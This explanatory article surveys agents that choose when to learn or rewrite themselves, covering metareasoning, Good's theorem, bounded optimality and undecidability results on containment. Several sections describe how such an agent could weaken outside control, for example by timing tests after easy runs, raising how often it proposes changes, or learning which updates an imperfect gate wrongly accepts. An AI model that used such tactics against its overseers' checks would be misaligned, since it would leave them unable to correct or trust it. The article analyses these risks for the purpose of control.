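# Predicting and controlling agents that decide when to apply their own learning process

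## What it means for an agent to choose when it learns

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or reward. Many agents also learn, meaning that experience or computation changes how they act later. Their designers usually decide in advance when this learning happens. For a smaller group of agents, learning is an action that they can take now, postpone or never take. Some of these agents can also rewrite their own code. Research on agents that choose when to learn goes back at least to the 1990s. Its two main practical questions are how much a person can know beforehand about what such an agent will become, and what a person can guarantee about it.

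Three versions of one machine show the difference. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building.

The first version learns after every observation. It stores an estimate of the reward that will follow each turn it could take at each junction in the building, and after every step it corrects the latest estimate a little. Q-learning, a standard method, works this way. In *Learning Fast and Slow*, Laird and Mohan (2018) use the term Level 1 for learning that runs automatically and that the agent can neither invoke nor suppress. The designers still make choices for the robot, such as the size of each correction, often by trial and error before the robot goes to work. *Position* (2026), which favours systems that keep learning from reward after deployment, recommends that researchers treat such tuning as part of the agent's working life.

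The second version leaves the factory with a finished policy (the part of an agent that maps what it has observed to what it does next) and drives for three months without learning anything. Engineers then collect its logs, train a new version, test it and install it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that all current AI models likewise learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that human experts do the learning for them by rebuilding them. Engineers train a language model in a long phase of text prediction, followed by a separate phase of training on human feedback, and they alone set this order.

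The third version has LEARN on its list of actions, alongside FORWARD, TURN and PICK UP. It can stop for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon to rework its routes, or put that off on a busy morning. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes agents built this way. They treat a learning algorithm like any other action that takes time, except that it may change the policy. The chance that an agent runs it depends on the agent's current policy and internal state. *Intermittent Learning* (2019) describes a similar arrangement for devices with intermittent power. Their actions include "learn", "infer" (apply what the device has already learned) and "decide", which picks between the two. Another action, "learnable", checks that learning is possible, since a clustering algorithm, for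 example, needs a minimum number of examples.

If the third robot spends ten minutes learning in the corner, it makes no deliveries during that time. The robot is a bounded agent, one with limited computing time or knowledge, so it has to judge whether a stretch of computation is worth the time, and it can judge badly.

### The basic terms

One rule in the robot's policy might be to head for the lift when carrying a parcel for the third floor. Reward is a number the agent receives as feedback, such as one point per delivered parcel. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximize its expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. The robot's utility function might count delivered parcels and subtract ten for every collision.

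Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat reward as a special case of utility, in which the utility of everything that has happened so far is simply the last reward received. Their agents add up utility over time with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ makes later utility count for less. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a parcel delivered now. Learning usually lowers utility now and raises it later, so γ affects whether LEARN is a better choice than FORWARD.

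A learning process is any procedure that changes the policy based on experience or computation, such as a nightly run in which the robot replays the day's routes and adjusts its estimates. Self-modification is a change to the agent's own policy, learning process, goals or code that results from the agent's own action. The robot modifies itself if it writes a faster route planner and overwrites the old file. Self-modification can also be accidental. Everitt and colleagues include a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, because the rover's own action has changed its later behavior. An agent's successor is either the agent that exists after a self-modification or a new agent that the old one builds. Whether the old agent has grounds to trust its successor is a separate, hard problem.

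An agent's behaviour can change without self-modification. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function from the whole history of actions and observations to the next action. Under this definition, the Q-learning robot may turn left at a junction on Monday and right on Friday while following the same policy all week, which is to correct its estimates and then take the turn with the highest one. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result. They define a learning rule as a function that selects one policy from a set of base policies for each history, and they show that any agent can be described as switching among base policies in this way, for infinitely many choices of the base set. For a given set, either the agent can at some point settle on one base policy for good, or it never stops switching.

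So one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has modified itself. One also has to know which parts of the program can change and what triggers a change. If "policy" means the robot's current map from situations to actions, the Q-learning robot does learn, but it does not modify itself, because its corrections do not result from any action it selects. Authors use the word differently, and *Goedel Machines*, an account of a program that rewrites itself, applies "policy" to all of a learner's modifiable components.

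### Start, content and retention

Engineers who retrain a robot make three separate decisions. They choose when the training starts, what it may alter (perhaps the route table but not the braking software), and whether to keep the new version or restore the old one. An agent's trigger condition is the condition under which it runs its learning process or modifies itself. The retention rule determines whether a change is kept or the earlier state is restored.

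For any of these decisions, designers can build a fixed rule into the agent, leave the choice to the agent, or give it to an outer loop. An outer loop is a fixed procedure outside the agent that starts, tests or accepts the agent's changes. The agent cannot edit this procedure.

| | Designers build in a fixed rule | An outer loop holds the decision | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The robot updates after every step | A server starts training every Sunday night | The robot selects LEARN when it expects a quiet hour |
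| Content | Only the route table can change | The server retrains one module at a time | The robot picks a skill to practise or a file to rewrite |
| Retention | Every update stays | The server installs a new version only if it passes a driving test | The robot compares its results before and after, and may restore the old version |

People wrote the rule in both of the first two columns, but the cases differ once the agent can edit its own code, because a rule stored inside the agent stays fixed only as long as none of the agent's actions can change it.

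Real systems can combine features from different columns. Rosie, a robot that Laird and Mohan describe, learns games and delivery tasks from an instructor's natural-language explanations. Its learning is deliberate, in that it makes acquiring missing knowledge a goal. But its designers fixed when it learns. Rosie always turns to the instructor when a task's definition is missing, and it always reviews an instructed task right after completing it, without reasoning about whether this is a good time. Dupoux and colleagues propose a similar design, which they have not built. A controller inside the agent would monitor signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and energy level, and switch learning on and off according to a hardwired table. An agent can thus start its own learning without having any influence over the conditions that trigger it.

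Designers can separately let the agent decide what to learn. The agent in *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) chooses its own learning target, because a complex environment contains more than anyone could learn in a reasonable time. The designer specifies only the general form of the target. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a paper on who controls the learning of self-improving agents, compares several language-model systems on who makes this decision. In STaR, a loop written by people orders the tasks and fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning from attempts that reached the right answer. Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, tracks its own abilities and picks its next task accordingly, but its procedure for acquiring new skills never changes.

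In 2018, Laird and Mohan reserved a separate level for deliberate changes to an agent's automatic learning mechanisms, and their only examples in artificial agents came from science fiction. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) treats such changes as current practice. It divides a learner into five editable parts: its update rule, the family of rules it can represent, the layout that information flows through, the computing substrate with its memory, and the scheduler that selects and approves edits. The family of rules determines the learner's capacity, or how rich a set of rules it can fit, and a learner with more capacity needs more data. An agent that can edit its scheduler can change its own trigger condition and retention rule.

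Deciding whether to keep a learned change also involves a timing problem. In the agents of Schmidhuber and colleagues, a separate procedure checks from time to time whether past changes have led to more reward and undoes those that have not. Rewards may arrive after an unknown delay, so checking too early undoes a good change and checking too late leaves a bad one in place. They conclude that nobody can specify a good time for the check in advance, and their design lets the agent's policy influence the timing.

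Unknown delays are one reason to let the agent decide when to learn. Laird and Mohan give another, which is that an urgent task may leave no time for learning, and a fixed schedule doesn't account for that. Liu and van der Schaar add that a learning loop designed for one kind of task can fail on another, and can stop suiting an agent as its abilities grow. They cite Voyager, which did better than versions that followed an expert's curriculum. That comparison provides evidence about choosing what to learn next, but almost none about choosing when to learn. Liu and van der Schaar also call for systematic studies before anyone relies on the general claim.

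Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call learning "passive" if only outside data or schedules trigger it and "active" if the agent initiates it. They describe change without any human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. They sort methods under the heading "when to evolve" by whether the change happens within a task or between tasks, which doesn't specify who chose the timing.

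### What prediction and control require

Predicting such an agent means knowing beforehand whether, when and how it will change itself. Controlling it means guaranteeing that some property still holds after every change, for example that a robot never exceeds walking pace near people.

Scheduled retraining makes an agent fairly easy to predict and control. The engineers know the retraining dates, and the policy doesn't change between them, so test results still apply until the next retraining. Limits on the agent's behavior can be guaranteed by induction. For example, if the first version keeps to the speed limit and the retention rule rejects any change that would make the agent exceed it, every later version keeps to the limit too.

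The robot could instead learn whenever a condition it cannot edit is met, such as three failed deliveries within an hour and a battery more than half full. Engineers would no longer know the dates in advance, but they could watch for the condition and search old logs to see how often it would have been met. Their predictions would still be less reliable than with fixed dates, because what the robot learns the first time changes which deliveries fail afterwards, and therefore when it learns again.

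If the robot can also edit the condition, the engineer can't predict when the fifth change will happen without knowing which condition will be in force by then. That depends on what the first four changes did, which depends on the data the robot encountered. A small mistake in predicting the first change therefore affects the predictions of all the later ones.

An agent that chooses when it learns can also weaken control, because more frequent changes give an imperfect test more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an outer loop that the robot cannot change tests every proposed change for speed. If the test is perfect, the induction holds whenever the changes come, so the guarantee survives even if we cannot predict them. But suppose the test wrongly passes one harmful change in a hundred. On a weekly schedule of 52 proposals a year, it lets through about one harmful change every two years,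 even if every proposal is harmful. If the robot has edited its trigger condition to "whenever idle" and makes 10,000 proposals a year, about a hundred harmful changes could get through in that time. Wang and colleagues describe a related danger. When a learner keeps choosing among update rules on limited evidence, the choice itself can overfit by favouring rules that merely happen to score well on the data at hand.

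The problem is worse if the robot also influences when the test runs. It may then learn to test just after a run of easy deliveries, which makes any recent change look good. Some requirements are also about timing itself, such as a ban on retraining while the robot carries medicine. An outer loop that checks finished changes but ignores when they began can't enforce these requirements.

### The agent outside its environment

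Most theories of rational agents start from a model in which these difficulties cannot arise. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, the environment returns a percept eₜ (an observation, often with a reward), and the policy picks the next action from the history a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. As Everitt and colleagues point out, actions in this model affect only the environment, and their effects reach the agent only through its percepts, so no action can overwrite the policy.

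*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the model with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game on a screen and acts on it through a controller. Because he is outside the game, he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is in the same position, since it weighs all computable environments but no computer could run it exactly. The paper's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on and is made of the same material. She can improve herself, so she needs a way to tell whether a change will help and whether it will preserve her goals.

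The standard model allows learning only inside the policy, as with the Q-learning robot, under an update rule fixed at the start. Wang and colleagues observe the same of classical learning theory, where parameters adapt but the mechanism that adapts them does not change. The model also ignores the resources that thinking uses. Schmidhuber and colleagues criticized the reinforcement learning of the 1990s for this, because its objective functions left out the time that learning and testing take. If learning is automatic and the resources it uses are ignored, the agent has no need to choose when to learn.

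Everitt and colleagues extend the model by making each action a pair, aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is a move in the world and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A policy that always names itself never modifies itself, and if only one name is available, the model reduces to the standard agent. The pair contains a name, such as a program text, because there are always more functions from histories to actions than there are actions, so the policies themselves cannot all be parts of actions. Self-modification takes no extra time in this model, since the agent makes its move and selects its next policy in the same step. The agent can also make any modification at any time, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is an overestimate. A model of a robot that has to stop delivering in order to learn must treat the time spent learning as a loss.

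## Learning when the expected gain exceeds the cost

The most direct rule an agent could use to decide when to learn is to learn whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald expressed this rule mathematically in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991). Metareasoning means reasoning about which computations to perform. If an agent could apply the rule exactly, engineers could specify the trigger condition before the agent started work, and anyone who knew the agent's estimates could calculate when it would learn.

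The rule uses a quantity called the value of computation, or VOC. For a computation c,

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | result of c)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the action that will look best after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second term is the expected utility of the action that looks best now. The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest VOC until no computation has a positive VOC, then acts.

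Suppose a delivery robot knows that the main corridor is worth 10. The back stairs are worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability, so 9 on average. If the robot doesn't study the floor plan, it takes the corridor and gets 10. If it studies the plan first, half the time it finds that the stairs are worth 14 and takes them, and otherwise it takes the corridor for 10. The average is 12, so studying the plan is worthwhile if its cost is less than 2. If the stairs were worth either 7 or 9, studying the plan would have no value, because no result could change the robot's route.

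### How much time must be left

Learning can benefit an agent at every later step, so its value depends on how many steps remain. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but earns nothing during the 10 steps it takes to learn. With T steps left, it earns T if it never learns. If learning raises its earnings to 1.2 per step, it earns 1.2 × (T − 10), which is more than T only if T is above 60. In general, if learning adds g per step, it increases total earnings only if T is above 10(1 + g)/g. This threshold is 30 steps for a gain of 0.5 and 210 for a gain of 0.05.

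The engineers can write the condition down, but it contains g, which the agent finds out only by learning. With 80 steps left, the agent earns 84 if learning raises its income to 1.2, 77 if learning raises it to 1.1, and 80 if it doesn't learn. If it considers the two rises equally likely, it expects 80.5 from learning and should go ahead, although half the time it will end up worse off. If it puts the chance of the smaller rise at 60 percent, it expects 79.8 and should keep working. The agent bases this estimate on earlier experience, and a modest difference in it can change whether the agent learns.

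Even when learning has a positive value, the agent may do better by waiting. Suppose 200 steps remain, and the agent earns 2 per step for the first 10 and 1 per step after that. Learning takes 10 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and raises its later earnings by 20%. The agent earns 210 if it never learns, 1.2 × 190 = 228 if it learns immediately, and 20 + 1.2 × 180 = 236 if it learns right after the first 10 steps. An agent that only compared learning now with never learning would start 10 steps too early. To choose the best time, it also needs to forecast how much it would give up by learning later.

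### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that obtaining free information before acting never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and raises it if the information might change the agent's choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Take the agent with 80 steps left and suppose it could find out for free whether learning would raise its income to 1.2 or to 1.1. It would learn only in the first case, and would earn 84 or 80, an average of 82. Without the information its best expectation was 80.5. The general proof works the same way. For possible results k,

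Σₖ P(k) maxₐ EU(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) EU(a | k)

The informed agent on the left picks the best action for each result, while the uninformed agent on the right has to pick one action for all of them. The uninformed agent can't do better, because the informed agent could also pick that one action for every result.

The proof needs several assumptions. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a "free" observation must not use up money, time or opportunities. The observation must also leave the agent's options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action.

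That last assumption matters a great deal for an agent whose learning process might damage its judgement. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds under the weaker condition that the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. This means that its current probability for a claim, supposing it will later give that claim 30 percent, must also be 30 percent. Ulysses doesn't meet this condition. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't trust that future belief, so he has good reason not to listen.

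Free information can also do harm when somebody else acts on a prediction of whether the agent will seek it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reliable predictor who has put money in one of two boxes and left the other empty. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box. If she predicted that he wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box. He considers both predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If he looks, he becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box. But before he looks, there is only an even chance that the black box contains anything, so this plan is worth $0.50. He is therefore better off not checking the weather, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain.

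This calculation uses causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice can bring about, and here the boxes have already been filled. If the chooser instead treats his choice as evidence about the prediction, not looking is still better, at about $2 versus $1 for looking. Skyrms had argued that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory and fails only in evidential decision theory. His example was a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects the chooser to leave a visible $1,000. An evidential theorist turns down a free look inside the opaque box because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz finds Skyrms's argument for the causal version unconvincing and offers the rain case against it.

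Wheeler reports the standard Bayesian reply that all such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. One can say that looking out of the window costs the chooser $0.50, but then an agent can't tell whether information is free until it has worked out who is predicting its behaviour and how they will respond. An agent with a public trigger condition is especially exposed, because a trading partner could read the condition and offer worse terms whenever she expected the agent to investigate.

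Imprecise perception may also make learning harmful. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even, and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she bets on odd and loses. Without looking, she would have considered both bets too expensive. The example depends on the disputed claim that she can't tell exactly what evidence she has received. If she could, she could work out the true position from it. Ahmed and Salow argue only that this is possible, which is enough to make the theorem less obvious than it seems.

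### One-step estimates

Computation usually has a cost, and calculating its value exactly is rarely practical. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the full VOC of a computation assumes the agent will continue optimally afterwards, and subtracts the cost of the entire sequence of computations. To evaluate one computation, the agent would therefore need the best plan for all the later ones, which can be harder to find than the best action.

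Russell and Wefald made the rule usable with two simplifications. The agent compares single computations instead of sequences, and it evaluates each one as if it had to act immediately afterwards. They tested this in Othello, where a computation is a step of looking ahead along some line of play. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* reports that their program soundly beat one using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the result. Their program examined significantly fewer positions, and both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from choosing what to examine. Russell and Wefald also showed that the second simplification is untenable in general. The result is good evidence that selective search can beat a conventional search in one game, but it doesn't show how close the program came to stopping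 at the best time.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models an agent that chooses among options of uncertain utility and can first run simulations at a fixed cost c each. The paper proves that whenever the one-step rule runs another simulation, the optimal policy would also run one, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

The reason is that it may take more than one result to change the agent's choice. Suppose the robot's usual route delivers a parcel on time 70 percent of the time. The robot knows nothing about a new route, so it treats every success rate as equally likely and estimates 50 percent. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success raises the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so no single simulation can change the choice, and the one-step rule stops immediately however small c is.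 But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, raise the estimate to 3/4. If the robot simulates once, and again only if the first simulation succeeds, its expected gain is 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017, and its expected cost is 1.5c. With c at 0.005, that cost is 0.0075, so the simulations are worth running.

The same error can stop an agent from starting a longer stretch of learning. In the 60-step example, the agent earns nothing extra until it has finished all 10 steps of learning. If it judged each step separately, the first would always look like a loss, so the agent would never begin, even with 1,000 steps left. It has to evaluate the 10 steps as a unit, so somebody must have decided beforehand how large a unit should be.

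Hay and colleagues also prove that if the one-step rule stops in the agent's present state and in every state it could reach by further computation, then the optimal policy stops in all of them too. The route example doesn't meet this condition, because after one success the one-step rule would run another simulation if c were small enough. They use this result to show that an agent choosing between an option with a known success rate λ and an option like the new route should never run more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 when λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01.

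In general, though, they can limit only the average number of simulations. Under the optimal policy, this average is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If perfect information would add 0.2 to expected utility and each simulation subtracts 0.01, the average can't exceed 20. A single run may still take far longer. Suppose a new option succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. As long as successes and failures keep balancing out and c is small enough, the best policy is to continue, even after the simulations have subtracted more utility than the decision was worth. An engineer could therefore predict how long such an agent deliberates on average, but couldn't set a maximum for any one occasion.

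Hay and colleagues show that a simpler method, giving each computation a fixed score and always running the one with the highest score, can also fail. In their example, the agent can examine either a risky option or a safer one, and a third option has a known value. Changing that known value alone can reverse which of the two the agent should examine first, so the designer can't rank the computations without knowing the agent's other options.

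A better approximation, the "blinkered" policy, considers any number of further simulations as long as they all concern the same option. This would solve the problem of the two successes. In tests with 25 options, it did significantly better than every other policy tested, while the one-step rule soon got stuck in positions where no single simulation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also tested a related method in Go on a 9×9 board. The program estimated an upper limit on the value of further simulations, stopped when that limit fell below a fixed cost, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against a version that used UCT, a common way of selecting simulations. The advantage was largest for intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were few simulations, and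 the saved ones added little when there were many. Hay and colleagues used trial games to set the cost at one millionth. In principle, the cost of using a simulation now is whatever it would contribute to a later move, but they doubt that anyone can estimate this accurately.

### Deciding whether to decide

The formulas so far leave out the time it takes to apply them. If the agent with 80 steps left can spend one step previewing how much it would learn, it has to calculate whether the preview is worthwhile. That calculation also takes time, so perhaps the agent should first work out whether to do the calculation, and so on without end.

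Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) analyses this regress. Lipman asks why an agent should be able to pick its decision procedure perfectly if it picks its actions imperfectly because picking better ones takes effort. In one of his examples, someone can take $100 or a second prize, which is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what follows from it. She could try to compute the answer, or she could first buy a book of algorithms to help her choose how to compute it. With each new option, she is uncertain how well it will work and how much time or money it will take.

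Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because logic already settles whether the number is prime. Lipman solves this by letting the agent treat logically impossible situations as possible until a computation rules them out. This also lets the agent average over the results a computation "might" have, as the VOC formula requires.

Lipman then builds up the agent's choices in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, level 1 adds every procedure for choosing among them, level 2 adds procedures for resolving uncertainty about the level 1 procedures, and so on. He looks for a point at which another level would add nothing new, because the existing levels already represent every uncertainty and include every way to reduce it. In general, no finite number of levels is enough, and neither is the infinite sequence of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, a procedure that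 uses one computation from each level in turn appears only after all of those levels. Lipman proves that the sequence does reach such a point if it continues far enough beyond infinity, in the sense of set theory, and if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal.

With that complete set of options, there is no contradiction in assuming that an agent with limited rationality chooses the option it considers best. Lipman thereby answers an objection to theories that make this assumption. The result is much less useful to an engineer, because the proof doesn't show how to construct the set of options and takes the agent's perceptions as given instead of deriving them from the facts. The theorist works through the levels, not the agent. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even at the end there is something the agent can't check.

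### Stopping the regress

In practice, designers stop the regress by fixing the top level. The agent may calculate whether to learn, but it never calculates whether to make that calculation. Instead, it applies a rule that takes little compute, such as the one-step rule, at set moments. This guarantees that the agent reaches a decision, and it makes the agent easier to predict if the agent can't edit the rule. The rule's errors remain, so an agent with a fixed one-step rule will keep stopping too early.

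Alternatively, the agent can learn the top level from experience. *Learning to select computations* describes thinking as a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices under uncertainty. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations, each of which has a cost. The process ends when the agent stops computing and acts. Metareasoning means finding a good policy for this process. If the agent finds one in advance, it can apply it quickly, and the designers don't have to derive the rule by hand. But finding the policy takes time and data, so somebody still has to decide when to train the agent and when to stop. Some self-modifying agents of the 1990s also learned when to evaluate their own policies.

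Bounded optimality takes a different approach, and asks only whether the whole program is a good one. Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it in 1995. A program is bounded optimal if, on the machine that runs it and in the given class of environments, no other program for that machine has a higher expected utility:

p* = argmax over programs p that run on machine M of E[U(p running on M)]

The time a program spends deliberating affects what it achieves, so an evaluation of its results already accounts for that time. Nobody has to show that each computation was worth the time it took.

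The agent in the earlier example has 80 steps left, and the two possible rises in its income are equally likely. A preview takes one step and reveals which rise the agent would get. Deciding whether to preview also takes one step.

| Program | Total if income would rise to 1.2 | Total if income would rise to 1.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learn | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Learn at once | 84 | 77 | 80.5 |
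| Preview, then learn only if the rise is 1.2 | 82.8 | 79 | 80.9 |
| Decide whether to preview, then do the same | 81.6 | 78 | 79.8 |

The best of the four programs previews without first evaluating whether it should. The most reflective program ranks last, even though it makes no mistakes, because its extra step of thought loses more than it can gain. This doesn't lead to a regress because the comparison is between complete programs, not the reasons a program might have for each step.

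Skyrms had reached a similar conclusion about deliberation in general. He imagines someone who is always offered more free information and can always put off the decision. Good's theorem seems to favour accepting each offer, but a person who accepted them all would never act. One therefore has to evaluate a strategy for deliberation as a whole, including the chance that it never ends in a decision.

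Bounded optimality shifts the difficulty to the designers, who must find the best of an enormous number of programs. Russell and Subramanian also proposed an easier target, a program that would match the best one in sufficiently hard cases if its machine were faster by some constant factor. Under either standard, which program qualifies depends on the assumed environments. If the smaller rise in the table has a probability of 80 percent, the program that never learns earns 80 on average and the one that previews earns 79.76. An engineer who doesn't know how much there is to learn can't tell which program is better.

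We also can't predict when a program will learn just from knowing that it is bounded optimal. The best program may have no explicit condition that triggers learning, only code that happens to produce good results on average. Its designers can run it on typical cases and record when it starts learning, but no general method can determine from a program's text whether it will ever start, because the problem is undecidable.

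## What can be predicted about a program that rewrites itself

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. A short proof shows that whether a program will ever modify itself is undecidable.

Suppose a robot's programming language has one instruction, REWRITE, that changes the program's own code. Suppose also that an engineer has a perfect predictor. She gives it the text of any program, and after a finite time it outputs "yes" if that program will ever execute REWRITE and "no" if it never will. She can then write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

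1. Contrary copies its own text from the part of memory that holds its code.
2. It runs the predictor, which it contains as a subroutine, on that text.
3. If the predictor outputs "yes", Contrary stops.
4. If the predictor outputs "no", Contrary executes REWRITE.

Contrary never rewrites itself if the predictor says it will, and rewrites itself immediately if the predictor says it won't. The predictor is wrong either way, so no perfect predictor exists. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author who looks up her own entry and does the opposite proves the catalogue wrong.

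Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Cantor constructed a number that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal.

If a program ever executes REWRITE, the engineer can find out by running it and waiting. But if it hasn't done so after a year, she still doesn't know whether it will later.

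### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine from any program's text and input whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Predicting whether a program will rewrite itself is at least as hard. We can change any program that doesn't contain REWRITE so that it executes REWRITE when it would otherwise stop. The new program rewrites itself if and only if the old one halts, so a method for predicting every rewrite would also solve the halting problem.

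In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general theorem about what programs compute, meaning which output they give for each input. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, and anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains the word REWRITE. It doesn't cover self-modification either, because two programs can give identical outputs although only one of them rewrites itself, but the diagonal argument covers self-modification directly.

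### What follows for harmful programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to harm. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T (a simple mathematical model of a computer) and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms humans. T has no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts, and a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm humans.

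The title is broader than this theorem. To get from the theorem to the title's claim, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human, must be able to simulate every Turing machine on every input. They also define containment strictly, so that a control procedure has to block every program that would do harm and allow all others. A procedure that blocked everything would prevent all harm, but it wouldn't meet this definition. They rule out an automatic procedure that stops every harmful program without stopping any harmless ones.

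They accept that approximate methods could still be useful, with an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but never zero. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a retention rule in the form of an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates to an agent. They construct an update, similar to Contrary, that runs the gate on itself and then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always reaches a decision must therefore sometimes accept an update that is not an improvement or reject one that is.

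Randomizing the gate doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins were right with a probability of at least two thirds on every update, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips, take the majority decision and be right every time, which is impossible. A low error rate can therefore only be an average over the updates that the gate is likely to receive. Engineers can measure that average when the updates come from a source that doesn't depend on the gate. But if the agent learns which updates the gate accepts, it may start to propose ones that the gate gets wrong, and the measured rate no longer applies.

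### Proofs about particular programs

Engineers rarely need a method that works for all programs, which is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

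Engineers can also restrict what the agent may become. If a robot can only switch among ten route planners, they can test all ten. Or they can use a cautious predictor, which outputs "never" if a program's text doesn't contain REWRITE and "possibly" if it does. This predictor is never wrong, even about Contrary. But it also outputs "possibly" for a program that contains REWRITE only in a line that never runs.

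Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER answers that epidemics and poverty are not arbitrary problems either, and that designers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Likewise, people could carry out any program by hand with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

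*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a related limit on formal proof, to conclude that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But the same distinction applies here, because the theorems show only that no general method can predict such a system on every possible input. Its behavior on the inputs it actually receives may still be predictable.

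CSER's answer works better the less a self-modifying agent can change. The robot with ten planners never runs arbitrary code, but an agent that can write, install and run any program does, at least in principle. Engineers can no longer use that agent's original design as a reason to expect only well-behaved programs. They would have to prove something about the parts that it cannot change. CSER also concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk.

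### Programs that have to stop

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary programs, and propose building only programs that are certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, engineers could in principle check whether its output is acceptable for all 2ᴸ inputs.

A network that runs in a loop is no longer guaranteed to stop. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests a global step counter, or a final state that the agent is certain to reach and cannot leave.

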